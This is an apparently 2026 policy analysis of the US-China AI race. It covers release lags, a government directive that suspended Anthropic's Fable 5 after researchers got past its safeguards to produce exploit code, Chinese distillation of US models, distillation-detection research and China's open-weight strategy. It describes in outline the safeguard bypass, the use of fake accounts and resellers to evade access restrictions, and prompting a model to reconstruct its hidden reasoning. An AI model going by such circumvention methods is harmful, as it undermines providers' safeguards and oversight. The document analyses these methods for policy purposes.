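The choice of starting date alone changes the lag by 105 days. The longest figure is unfair to Moonshot, though, because it compares Anthropic's internal date with Moonshot's public one. The February version of Mythos Preview may also have been weaker than the one Anthropic announced in April. A fair comparison uses the same stage for both companies:

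gap in internal use = gap in general release + leader's waiting time − follower's waiting time

Release dates accurately show the gap between two companies only if both wait equally long between first using a model internally and releasing it. If Anthropic waits 105 days and Moonshot waits 30, release dates understate Anthropic's lead by 75 days. Moonshot hasn't said when its staff began using Kimi K3. Its public release date is also ambiguous, because customers got the model on July 16 but Moonshot promised the weights by July 27.

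### The control on model weights

The US government has tried twice to control exports of models as well as chips. The first attempt, in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). That threshold is about ten times the compute DeepSeek needed to pre-train V4-Pro. BIS also extended the control to the weights of some models trained abroad, through a foreign direct product rule.

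This control applied to the file containing a model's parameters. An American company could still let foreigners use its model over the internet, because they would not receive the file. Open-weight models were exempt.

Morrison Foerster notes that BIS never enforced the control on weights and formally removed it on November 19, 2026, along with most of the Diffusion Rule.

### The directive of June 12, 2026

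The second attempt went much further. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, three days after Fable 5's release, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. BIS had used the same kind of letter to restrict Nvidia's H20.

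Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. Its other models stayed online. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites reports that a US company had warned senior officials that the method gave access to the model's hacking abilities. The letter relied on two legal powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in countries such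 as China and Russia. According to a Fox Business headline, the administration blamed Anthropic's "recklessness".

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) makes the discovery sound minor. It says the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the work with weaker models, several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the exploit code, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests while trying to redeploy the model, so they aren't neutral evidence. They also don't rule out a more serious bypass that nobody had found yet.

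The government relaxed the order in two steps. On June 26, a second letter allowed certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, but Fable 5 stayed offline. On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of the risk that they would reach the wrong users. Access returned on July 1.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the method in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests, which go to the weaker Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic made four commitments:

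- It would give the government earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- It would report significant bypasses and patterns of misuse quickly.
- It would provide staff and compute for joint security research.
- It would work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* says it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a "fragile truce".

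Lawyers doubted that the Commerce Department had the power to do this. Mayer Brown says the department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also never imposed a worldwide license requirement on these grounds. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS had held for years that a foreigner who uses software on an American server receives no export, as long as the person can't download it and gets no code, license key or controlled technology. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS didn't already have it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Mayer Brown does accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence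 services.

Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. It warned that if every company had to recall models over one narrow bypass, nearly all new releases would stop.

Some of the strongest objections came from allied countries. Writing from Britain, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) say in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. They recommend that these countries keep open-weight models as a hedge. The best of those models are Chinese, so an order meant to keep American technology from adversaries also gave allies a reason to rely on Chinese technology. Woodward and Rogoyski recognize that this hedge is politically vulnerable.

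The shutdown also makes Fable 5's release date ambiguous. Kimi K3 came out 37 days after Fable 5's launch but 15 days after its return. By then, customers had been able to use Fable 5 for less than three weeks in total.

### Why companies wait or hurry

Safety work delays American releases by weeks. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number working on safeguards, and internal and outside testers spent thousands of hours trying to break those safeguards. Scaling01 thinks the true gap between American and Chinese models could be another month wider because American companies test more thoroughly. Chinese companies sometimes delay releases for safety work too, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3's weights.

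Government review delays releases in both countries, through voluntary early access in the United States and checks on chatbots in China. On June 26, the day the Commerce Department eased its order against Anthropic, another American developer said it was limiting its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. It called this a "short-term step" and expected wider access within weeks. The process is officially voluntary, but Anthropic's experience gives other companies a strong reason to cooperate.

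A company short of chips may have to delay a finished model or limit its use, as Moonshot did with K3. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic let most subscribers use only half of their weekly allowance on it, and after July 7 they had to pay extra. This suggests the model was expensive to run or that Anthropic lacked the capacity to offer more of it.

Financial pressure mostly pushes companies to release models sooner. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that developers need so much investment that they publicize a stream of releases with small improvements, along with warnings about how dangerous their models are. A stock listing makes good news more valuable. Z.ai released GLM-4.7 and MiniMax released M2.1 in late December 2025, about two weeks before their shares began trading in Hong Kong. But both companies were already releasing a new model every two or three months, so the listings may have had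 little effect on the dates.

Companies may also time launches to answer a competitor, but launching soon after one is weak evidence of this. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol came out a week before Kimi K3, but American companies had launched or announced at least seven leading models since February 5, on dates spread fairly evenly. More than a third of the days between then and K3's release were launch days or fell within a week after one, so a Chinese company choosing a date at random would often seem to be responding to an American launch.

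### Did politics decide the Chinese dates?

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said at the time that the technology was real but the timing was political. He compared the release to Huawei's launch of a phone in 2023 during talks over export controls. In his view, China wanted to show the new administration that the controls were futile.

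R1's release date also has ordinary explanations. DeepSeek had shown a preview of R1 in November and released V3, the model it was built on, on December 26. Companies often try to finish work before the Chinese New Year holiday, which was about to begin. Moonshot released a reasoning model on the same day as R1, which fits a common deadline at least as well as a political plan. The fall in US markets that made R1 famous came a week later.

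Even if DeepSeek chose R1's release date for political effect, this hardly affects the measured gap. OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, on September 12, 2024, and the full version on December 5. R1 came 130 days after the preview and 46 days after the full version. Moving R1's release by a week to coincide with the inauguration would change each figure by seven days, while measuring from the full version of o1 instead of the preview shortens the lag by 84 days.

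There is less reason to think that Moonshot timed Kimi K3 for political effect. It released the model in July, two weeks after the Commerce Department withdrew its order against Anthropic and while members of Congress were trying to add chip restrictions to the defense bill. That timing made the release useful to people who argue that American controls don't work. But Moonshot had released K2 Thinking in November, K2.5 in January and K2.6 in April, so a July launch roughly fit its usual schedule. K3.1 Pro followed in October.

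### Models the public hasn't seen

On July 17, the day after K3's launch, scaling01 suspected in a post that American companies were holding back their most capable models because of legal uncertainty. scaling01 also guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 had already finished training. The guess about training now looks plausible, since both models came out within about two months and testing alone takes weeks.

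The best evidence about unreleased models comes from METR, an independent evaluator. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, training compute and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

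METR measured this on Anthropic's version of the ECI:

| Analysis | Speed since October 2025 (earlier speed = 1) |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

The last row is a reason not to apply Anthropic's figure to the whole American industry. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. METR also guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, which would make early internal access to a strong model more valuable.

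Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions, but not the details needed to test them.

Including unreleased models visibly changes the trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could suggest steady progress with a single jump at Mythos. That explanation no longer works once the internal models are included. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also considers it plausible that Anthropic's models as of July 15 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research.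 Kimi K3 came out the next day, and commentators compared it with the models Anthropic was selling.

Faster progress means that a given wait conceals a bigger lead:

hidden lead in points = months of waiting × leader's gain per month

A three-month wait before release hides 3.5 ECI points of progress at the American frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year, and 7 points at twice that pace. The wait adds three months to the backward-looking gap in both cases, but it adds more to the forward-looking gap when the frontier is moving faster. If Chinese models gain 8.5 points a year, as scaling01's trend line suggested in July, they need about five months to make up 3.5 points and about ten to make up 7.

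Chinese companies also have unreleased models, such as Moonshot's unfiltered K3.1 Pro, and no outside evaluator has had METR's kind of access to a Chinese laboratory. Mythos Preview's wait was also unusually long, as it was the first model that Anthropic documented in a system card without putting it on general sale. If American companies typically wait one to three months before releasing a model and Chinese companies wait a few weeks (the Chinese figure is a guess), the gap between models in internal use would be about four to eight months, compared with three to six between public models.

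### Whom does withholding delay?

Withholding a model helps only if it delays the people who would misuse it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* examines this with a mathematical model of three groups: sophisticated adversaries such as foreign intelligence agencies, opportunistic criminals, and defenders spread across many organizations. If a laboratory restricts its model, adversaries and defenders must each find a substitute by stealing weights, distilling a model or downloading a rival's. The paper assumes that the time this takes is random, with a constant chance of success at each moment. In the baseline case, adversaries need about 12.6 months on average and defenders about 17.

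The value of having access, counted in years and giving less weight to the distant future, is:

discounted access = rate ÷ (discount rate × (rate + discount rate))

The rate is one divided by the average time in years, and the baseline discount rate is 0.35. Adversaries get 2.09 discounted years and defenders get 1.90, so restriction gives adversaries an advantage of about 67 days. In general, restriction favors whichever group finds substitutes faster. Restriction can still be the better policy if it prevents enough crime by people who would never have found a substitute.

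The study compares four policies: permanent restricted access, early access for selected defenders followed by publication of the weights, immediate publication with safeguards, and immediate publication with minimal safeguards. In the baseline case, early defender access does slightly better than immediate publication with safeguards. But immediate publication with safeguards was best in 43.6% of 2,048 combinations of assumptions, compared with 31.3% for early defender access, 18.3% for restricted access and 6.8% for immediate publication with minimal safeguards.

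Those percentages depend on the ranges the author chose, so they aren't probabilities. Restricted access was best in only 7.7% of cases with narrow ranges but 32.3% with wide ones, almost as often as publication with safeguards (33.4%). The assumed benefits of openness matter just as much. Restricted access was best in 31.5% of cases when those benefits were in the lowest quarter of their range, but only 6.5% when they were in the highest. The model is therefore more useful for showing what to measure than for choosing a policy.

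Its baseline also looks too slow for 2026. K3.1 Pro's weights came out seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and both attackers and defenders could download them on the same day. Adding this kind of release as another route for both groups, with an average delay of seven months, cuts the adversaries' advantage from 67 days to about 11. The main argument against withholding is therefore weaker when a Chinese company will soon give everyone a substitute, though withholding also delays access for less time. After such a release, the advantage depends on which group puts the model to use first.

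The study also gives the chance that a typical selected defender deploys protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the early-access period ends:

chance = d ÷ (d + a) × (1 − e^(−(d + a) × period in years))

Here d and a are the yearly rates at which defenders deploy protection and adversaries find substitutes. At the baseline rates, where defenders need 4.8 months on average, a seven-month head start like Mythos Preview's gives defenders a 63% chance of deploying protection in time. If adversaries need only seven months on average, the chance is 54%. If defenders also need a year on average, as a hospital or water company might, it falls to 29%. Faster patching could therefore help more than a longer delay.

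The case for the June directive is mixed under the model's reasoning. If Kimi K2.7 could find the software flaws described in Amazon's report, China already had a substitute for that ability, and the order mainly took a tool away from defenders. The case was stronger for restricting Mythos 5's full hacking ability, since even Kimi K3, a month later, was far behind at exploiting software flaws. But Anthropic was already limiting Mythos 5 to trusted partners before the order arrived.

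## How much does Chinese progress owe to training on US models' outputs?

Distillation has probably saved Chinese developers some months, mostly in coding and agent work. There is good evidence that several Chinese companies collected a lot of output from American models, but much less evidence of how they used it or how much it helped. The US government's claim that distillation is the core of their work goes well beyond the published evidence.

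### How distillation works

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described the original method in 2015. At each position in a text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of Australia is", the stronger model (the teacher) might give "Canberra" 90% and "Sydney" 6%. The weaker model (the student) learns to match the whole list by minimizing:

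loss = −Σ (teacher's probability × ln(student's probability))

The sum covers the whole vocabulary, often more than 100,000 tokens. The student therefore learns that "Sydney" is a plausible mistake and "banana" is not, as well as learning the right answer. Outsiders can't do this with a closed model, because paid services don't give customers the full probabilities. Nathan Lambert, who helps train the open Olmo models, explains this in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

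A customer gets only text, so the student learns to predict the tokens the teacher actually wrote:

loss = −ln(student's probability of the teacher's token)

A developer writes prompts, collects the teacher model's responses, discards the bad ones and trains the student model on the rest through supervised fine-tuning. In one 2024 project, described by AsiaOne, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University picked about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with GPT-4o mini. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

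The teacher can also act as a judge, scoring the student's own attempts during reinforcement learning. What the student can learn depends on the method:

| Method | What the student can learn | What it can't learn this way |
|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | The teacher's full range of likely continuations | Skills that the training texts don't call for |
| Final answers | Facts, style and format | How the teacher reached the answer |
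| Reasoning traces | Ways to break down a problem and check the work | Reliable skill on harder problems, which takes practice |
| Agent transcripts | When to use tools and how to recover from errors | How to handle mistakes the teacher never makes |
| Teacher as judge | Which of its own attempts are better | Skills that appear in none of its attempts |

American companies usually hide their models' full reasoning, so developers who train on those models' outputs try to get it indirectly. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This produces a plausible reconstruction, which may differ from how Claude actually solved the problem.

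Using a teacher model to grade a student model's attempts takes a lot of queries. A training run with 100,000 tasks and 16 attempts at each would need 1.6 million grades, about ten times as many exchanges as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek for all purposes. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert also argues that Chinese companies couldn't afford to use a model as expensive as Fable this way.

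Training on another model's outputs mostly gives the student model a starting point. In reinforcement learning, the student has to generate its own attempts, which takes most of the compute. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, points out that DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it examples of reasoning. This worked, though less efficiently and with some odd behavior.

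### The accusations

On February 12, 2026, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had used third-party routers to get around its geographic restrictions, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. Anthropic published figures for three companies eleven days later. In June it accused Alibaba in a letter to lawmakers, which Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, describes:

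| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for the first three companies together |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | |
| Alibaba (April 22 to June 5) | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 |

Lambert estimates that the Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is a lot for fine-tuning, given that the set for Olmo 3 had about 20 billion. At $25 per million tokens, the April price of Anthropic's model, the text would cost roughly $4 million to $10 million, while ten thousand H200s would cost about $300 million. Distillation is therefore a cheap way for a company short of chips to use someone else's compute.

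Anthropic's evidence that these companies were behind the accounts seems fairly strong. Anthropic traced the accounts using IP addresses, payment patterns and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also detected MiniMax's activity before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. But outsiders can't check the logs, and Anthropic couldn't see what happened to the text afterwards.

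The counts could be too high or too low. Some of the traffic may have been engineers using Claude to write software, which isn't distillation. But resellers in China sell logs of their customers' conversations to model developers, and those conversations may look like ordinary use to Anthropic.

The US government made the broadest accusation on September 8, when the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency) published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. They also said the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

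The agencies gave no data that readers could use to test these claims, and some of the details are inconsistent. They said that DeepSeek distilled several models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the dates would still be wrong. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can download and distill without a fake account.

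Chinese researchers have described some distillation themselves. Reuters found examples in more than 300 papers, patents and other documents, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* draws on dozens of papers from 2024 to 2026. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to make training material in other languages for smaller Qwen models. These papers are reliable evidence that the practice is common, but they mostly concern small models and particular skills, so they don't show how much distillation contributed to a model like Kimi K3.

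### Testing a model for its teacher

Researchers have begun to examine models themselves for signs that they were trained on another model's outputs. Chinese models sometimes identify themselves as Claude, which Lambert attributes to training on Claude's text. But Claude's answers are also widespread on the web, so a model could learn to do this without its developer querying Claude.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare a model with an earlier version of itself. They give both versions text written by a possible teacher and measure how surprising each finds it:

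score = earlier version's average loss − newer version's average loss

A high score means the newer version predicts this teacher's text much better than the earlier one did. The researchers repeat this with several possible teachers and pick the one with the highest score. They tested the method on 19 small models they had distilled themselves, with four possible teachers each, and almost always picked the right one. When they used the same measure without comparing against the earlier version, they picked the right teacher for only 29% of the models trained on Llama and for none of the others.

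The test pointed to DeepSeek's R1 as the teacher of Alibaba's QwQ-32B, so Chinese companies may also be learning from each other. The method needs the student's probabilities, which anyone can get from an open-weight model. Its main weakness is that the researchers validated it only for models with a single teacher and fine-tuning as the last stage of training. A model like K3 may have had several teachers and extensive reinforcement learning after fine-tuning. One of the paper's authors works at OpenAI, though the code is public.

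Two other methods are at an earlier stage. In *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, Chen and Du (2026) train some models with the teacher's reasoning and others without it, then check which group a suspect model resembles. They identified every distilled model at a 2% significance level, but tested only one small teacher and one type of small student model. *Watermark Basins* (2026) looks for a hidden statistical pattern that the teacher's owner has added to the teacher's text. Both rewriting the text before training and further fine-tuning weaken the signal. None of the three studies looked for Claude's influence on Kimi K3.

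### The Chinese reply and the case of Kimi K3

China's Commerce Ministry called the September accusations groundless (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). It said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and that treating distillation as an attack was a double standard. In private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. Chinese government documents encourage distillation but don't tell companies to use American models.

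The ministry is right that distillation is common and not itself illegal. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to build competing models from their outputs, but that is a matter of contract, and Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. Using fake identities may break other laws. American developers can learn from Chinese open-weight models much more freely. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* cites Thinking Machines, an American company that used data from Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its Inkling model.

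The most specific dispute is about Kimi K3. In July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had come out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that Moonshot deserved a Guinness record if it had done all the work in 15 days (Wallstreetcn, *白宫高官指控Kimi"偷师"Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*).

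Xia left out Fable's first launch on June 9. Even counting that launch, the public had access to Fable for a total of only about 18 days before K3 came out. That is far too short to build a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, but it could be long enough to collect answers and add them to the last stage of fine-tuning. Lambert thinks Fable probably had no effect on K3. This time limit doesn't apply to older Claude models, which Moonshot could have used for much longer.

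*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who saw no evidence for Kratsios's claim and pointed to K3's technical innovations. One innovation changes how the model's layers use the results of earlier layers. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that in Moonshot's experiments, this design matched the standard one with 20% less training compute. Moonshot couldn't have learned the design from Claude's answers, because they don't reveal how Claude is built.

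Anthropic has a lot to gain from the accusations, because it competes with these companies and has long supported export controls. It argues that distillation strengthens the case for the controls. If Chinese progress comes from copying, it isn't evidence that the controls failed. US officials can use the same argument to defend their policy. Some of the skeptics have interests too, since Beren's company, Zyphra, and Lambert's Olmo project both train on other models' outputs.

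### Would Chinese progress stop without American models?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Kyle Chan, a China analyst who testified to Congress in April, also said distillation could not fully explain Chinese progress.

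A Chinese company that could improve only by copying would always trail by at least the time it takes to collect a new American model's answers and train on them. The gap would grow with each American release, shrink when the copy came out and almost never close. This is roughly what has happened. American companies have built every leading model on the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023, with Chinese models months behind.

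But a company could show the same pattern without training on another company's outputs. The gap would rise and fall anyway because companies release models at intervals. A company with fewer chips can also stay close by reproducing methods that others have shown to work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that the companies with the most compute have made many of the most important discoveries, including reasoning models.

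Hacking is a better test of how much Chinese models depend on copying, because Anthropic's safeguards block most of the answers a developer would want to copy. K3 was weak at hacking, as we would expect if its abilities came from copying, but K3.1 Pro was much stronger three months later. Chinese developers can evidently make large gains in a field where they have little to copy.

The number of exchanges with Claude also didn't predict which Chinese company would do best. MiniMax had nearly four times as many as Moonshot in Anthropic's February figures, but Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was the strongest Chinese model on Epoch AI's index that spring. This is only weak evidence, since Anthropic counted only the use of Claude it detected. Lambert says the strongest model often isn't the best teacher, because mixing in text that doesn't suit the student model can make the student worse.

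A model trained on another model's outputs can also surpass it. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once better than the larger Opus, which Lambert attributes largely to good distillation from Opus. K3 ranked above Fable 5 in Arena's blind comparisons of web page code. Training on US models' outputs therefore doesn't set a fixed limit on how good Chinese models can get, though passing the leader in one skill is much easier than passing it overall.

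The best guess is that losing access to US models' outputs would set the most reliant Chinese companies back a few months. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic thinks the American lead would be six to nine months longer without distillation, which implies a larger effect. Beren expects little harm, because Chinese companies could pay experts to write examples, as American companies do. They prefer to copy because it is faster and cheaper. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent developers more than large technology companies, which have plenty of their own data.

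### Countermeasures and their costs

**Account checks** have had limited success because an industry exists to get around them. Chinese resellers supply foreign phone numbers and fake identity documents, and sometimes recruit people in poor countries to pass checks in person. Their customers include students and programmers as well as AI companies, and pay as little as a tenth of the official price. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The traffic can be hard to spot when it is spread across many accounts. Alibaba's alleged campaign averaged about 26 exchanges per account per day. Anthropic has tightened checks on educational accounts, security researchers and startups, which also makes access harder for honest users in those groups.

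**Hidden reasoning** makes a model harder to copy. Google once showed users Gemini's reasoning but soon hid it, probably to make copying harder. But hiding it also makes it harder for customers to see why a model made a mistake, and outside researchers lose material they had used in their work.

The three US agencies recommend that companies subtly **alter their answers** to suspected distillers, which would make the stolen data less useful. Mistakes could be common, because nearly all customers are innocent. Suppose one account in a thousand belongs to a distiller, and a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of the others. Only about 8% of the flagged accounts would then belong to distillers, and the other flagged customers would get worse answers without knowing why.

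**Sanctions** would punish the Chinese companies themselves. Anthropic suggested penalizing bad behavior and noted that Alibaba is listed in New York. In June, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on the Entity List. The administration held back to avoid a bigger conflict with Beijing. Beijing has since threatened countermeasures if Washington acts against Chinese AI companies over distillation. The State Department has instead told its diplomats to draw attention to the problem abroad, according to Fudan University.

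**Legislation** could hurt American companies too. According to a summary by bayesiansapien (2026), *The Distillation Panic*, Lambert warns that officials and lawmakers are confusing an ordinary training method with fraud and with breaking into models. He thinks the resulting bills and orders could burden American companies that build on Chinese models. Several prominent companies do so, according to Hsiao (2026), *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. A law against fake accounts and resellers would avoid this problem, but it would be hard to enforce against people in China.

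**Closing outside access** would work best and cost the most. A company could offer its strongest models only in its own products and not let other businesses connect their software to them. Lambert doubts that any leading company will give up that market. The June order that shut down Fable 5 stopped Chinese companies from querying it, but it also cut off everyone else.

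## What is China's own strategy, and where does it lead?

China's strategy is to get good, cheap AI into wide use at home and abroad while depending less on American technology. China leads the United States in the spread of open-weight models, in the number of research papers, and in electricity and factory robots. The United States leads in investment and, as far as anyone can measure, in how many people use AI. There is little evidence so far that wide use will give China the best models.

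### Why most leading Chinese developers publish their weights

A company short of chips can reach far more people by publishing its weights than by serving everyone itself. When a business in Chicago runs DeepSeek's V4-Pro on rented Nvidia chips, DeepSeek supplies no compute at all. V4-Pro needs about 98 billion operations per token. At 40% of an H200's top speed, serving a trillion tokens a day would need:

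(98 billion × 1 trillion) ÷ (86,400 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second) ≈ 2,800 chips

The real number would be higher, because chips usually run well below 40% of their top speed when generating answers. DeepSeek gives up the income from those tokens, but it couldn't have earned it without the chips anyway.

Publishing also lets developers build on each other's work. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, gives several examples. DeepSeek made one of its small reasoning models by further training Alibaba's Qwen. ByteDance turned another Qwen model into a video-captioning model, which in late 2025 was the most downloaded model on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Jin and colleagues found that outsiders' best versions matched or beat the official releases in every size class. The advantage was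 largest for small models, so outside help probably does less for a frontier model.

Open weights also make Chinese models easier to trust. A foreign hospital that won't send patient records to a server in China can run a Chinese model on its own machines, and it can't lose access the way Anthropic's customers did in June. But this advantage is limited. Days after the June order, Fortune (2026) reported that Japan might turn to OpenAI to strengthen its cyber defenses, replacing one American company with another. Luong cites a US government finding that DeepSeek's models are more vulnerable to cyber risks than comparable American ones, and running a model locally doesn't fix that.

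Chinese companies also lose less revenue by giving models away, because customers in China are less willing to pay for software. Low prices help them win users abroad. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored the same on the Artificial Analysis index, but K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. A popular free model is good publicity too. MiniMax raised $619 million when it listed in Hong Kong that month, and its share price doubled on the first day.

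The Chinese government has encouraged the rise of open-weight models but didn't start it. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, traces that rise to the scramble that followed the first chip controls and the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. Jin and colleagues find earlier official support for open-source software, in policies going back to 2015 that link openness to attracting developers, setting technical standards and relying less on foreign suppliers. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for open-source AI development. Luong does not settle whether China prefers openness or was forced into it.

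### Flagship models that stay closed

The companies with the most chips and customers have less reason to publish their models' weights. Alibaba runs a large cloud business, and if it publishes a model's weights, rival clouds can sell access to that model. On November 16, 2026, it launched Qwen4-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, without publishing the weights. Access costs $1.50 per million input tokens (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*).

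Withholding Qwen4-Max's weights was closer to a return to normal for Alibaba, although Stan contrasts it with earlier Qwen flagships. According to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), Qwen3.8-Max, released in August, was the first model in the Max line whose weights Alibaba published. Alibaba still plans to publish smaller Qwen4 models. Qwen4-Max also isn't clearly too good to give away. It came first on four of the 16 benchmarks in Alibaba's announcement, and American models or Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 led the other 12.

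Chinese companies may follow Meta's example. Meta published its Llama models for years, but by late 2025 it reportedly planned to keep its next flagship closed, partly because Chinese developers had learned from Llama. Openness appeals most to a company that is behind and wants attention. If Moonshot or DeepSeek took the lead and had enough chips to serve its own customers, it would have good reasons to stop publishing its best models.

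### Do open models and factories reinforce each other?

Luong argues that China's strategy creates two feedback loops. In the first, a developer publishes a model, others adapt it and share their improvements, and the next model starts from a better base and attracts more users. In the second, cheap open models let factories, warehouses and robot makers use AI. Their work generates data that isn't available on the web, which improves the models, and better models have more uses.

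Small, specialized models connect the two. A camera system that checks parts on a production line needs a small vision model, which a company can adapt from an open one in days. Luong cites Nvidia researchers who think small models can handle most of the routine steps in AI agents' work at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost of frontier models. Chip controls barely affect small models because they need little compute, so Luong concludes that US policy may be aimed at the wrong part of the competition.

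There is good evidence for the first half of the first loop. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face in August 2025, and late that year they made up seven of the ten most downloaded models. Developers have made more than 100,000 variants of Qwen. But when Qwen runs on someone else's server, Alibaba learns about its use only from what people choose to publish, whereas OpenAI can see what ChatGPT's users ask for and where the model fails. American companies can also use the improvements that Qwen's users publish.

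Even less evidence supports the second loop. Luong's clearest example is a factory in Guangdong where camera data helped AI inspect products, which cut repairs by 20% and saved a little over $140,000 a year. But pictures of that factory's faulty parts won't teach a model to write software, and may not help much in a factory that makes something else. Companies would also have to share their data. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, complained in 2025 that China's high-quality data were "fragmented and scattered". The government is trying to change this with public data platforms and accounting rules that let companies count data as an asset.

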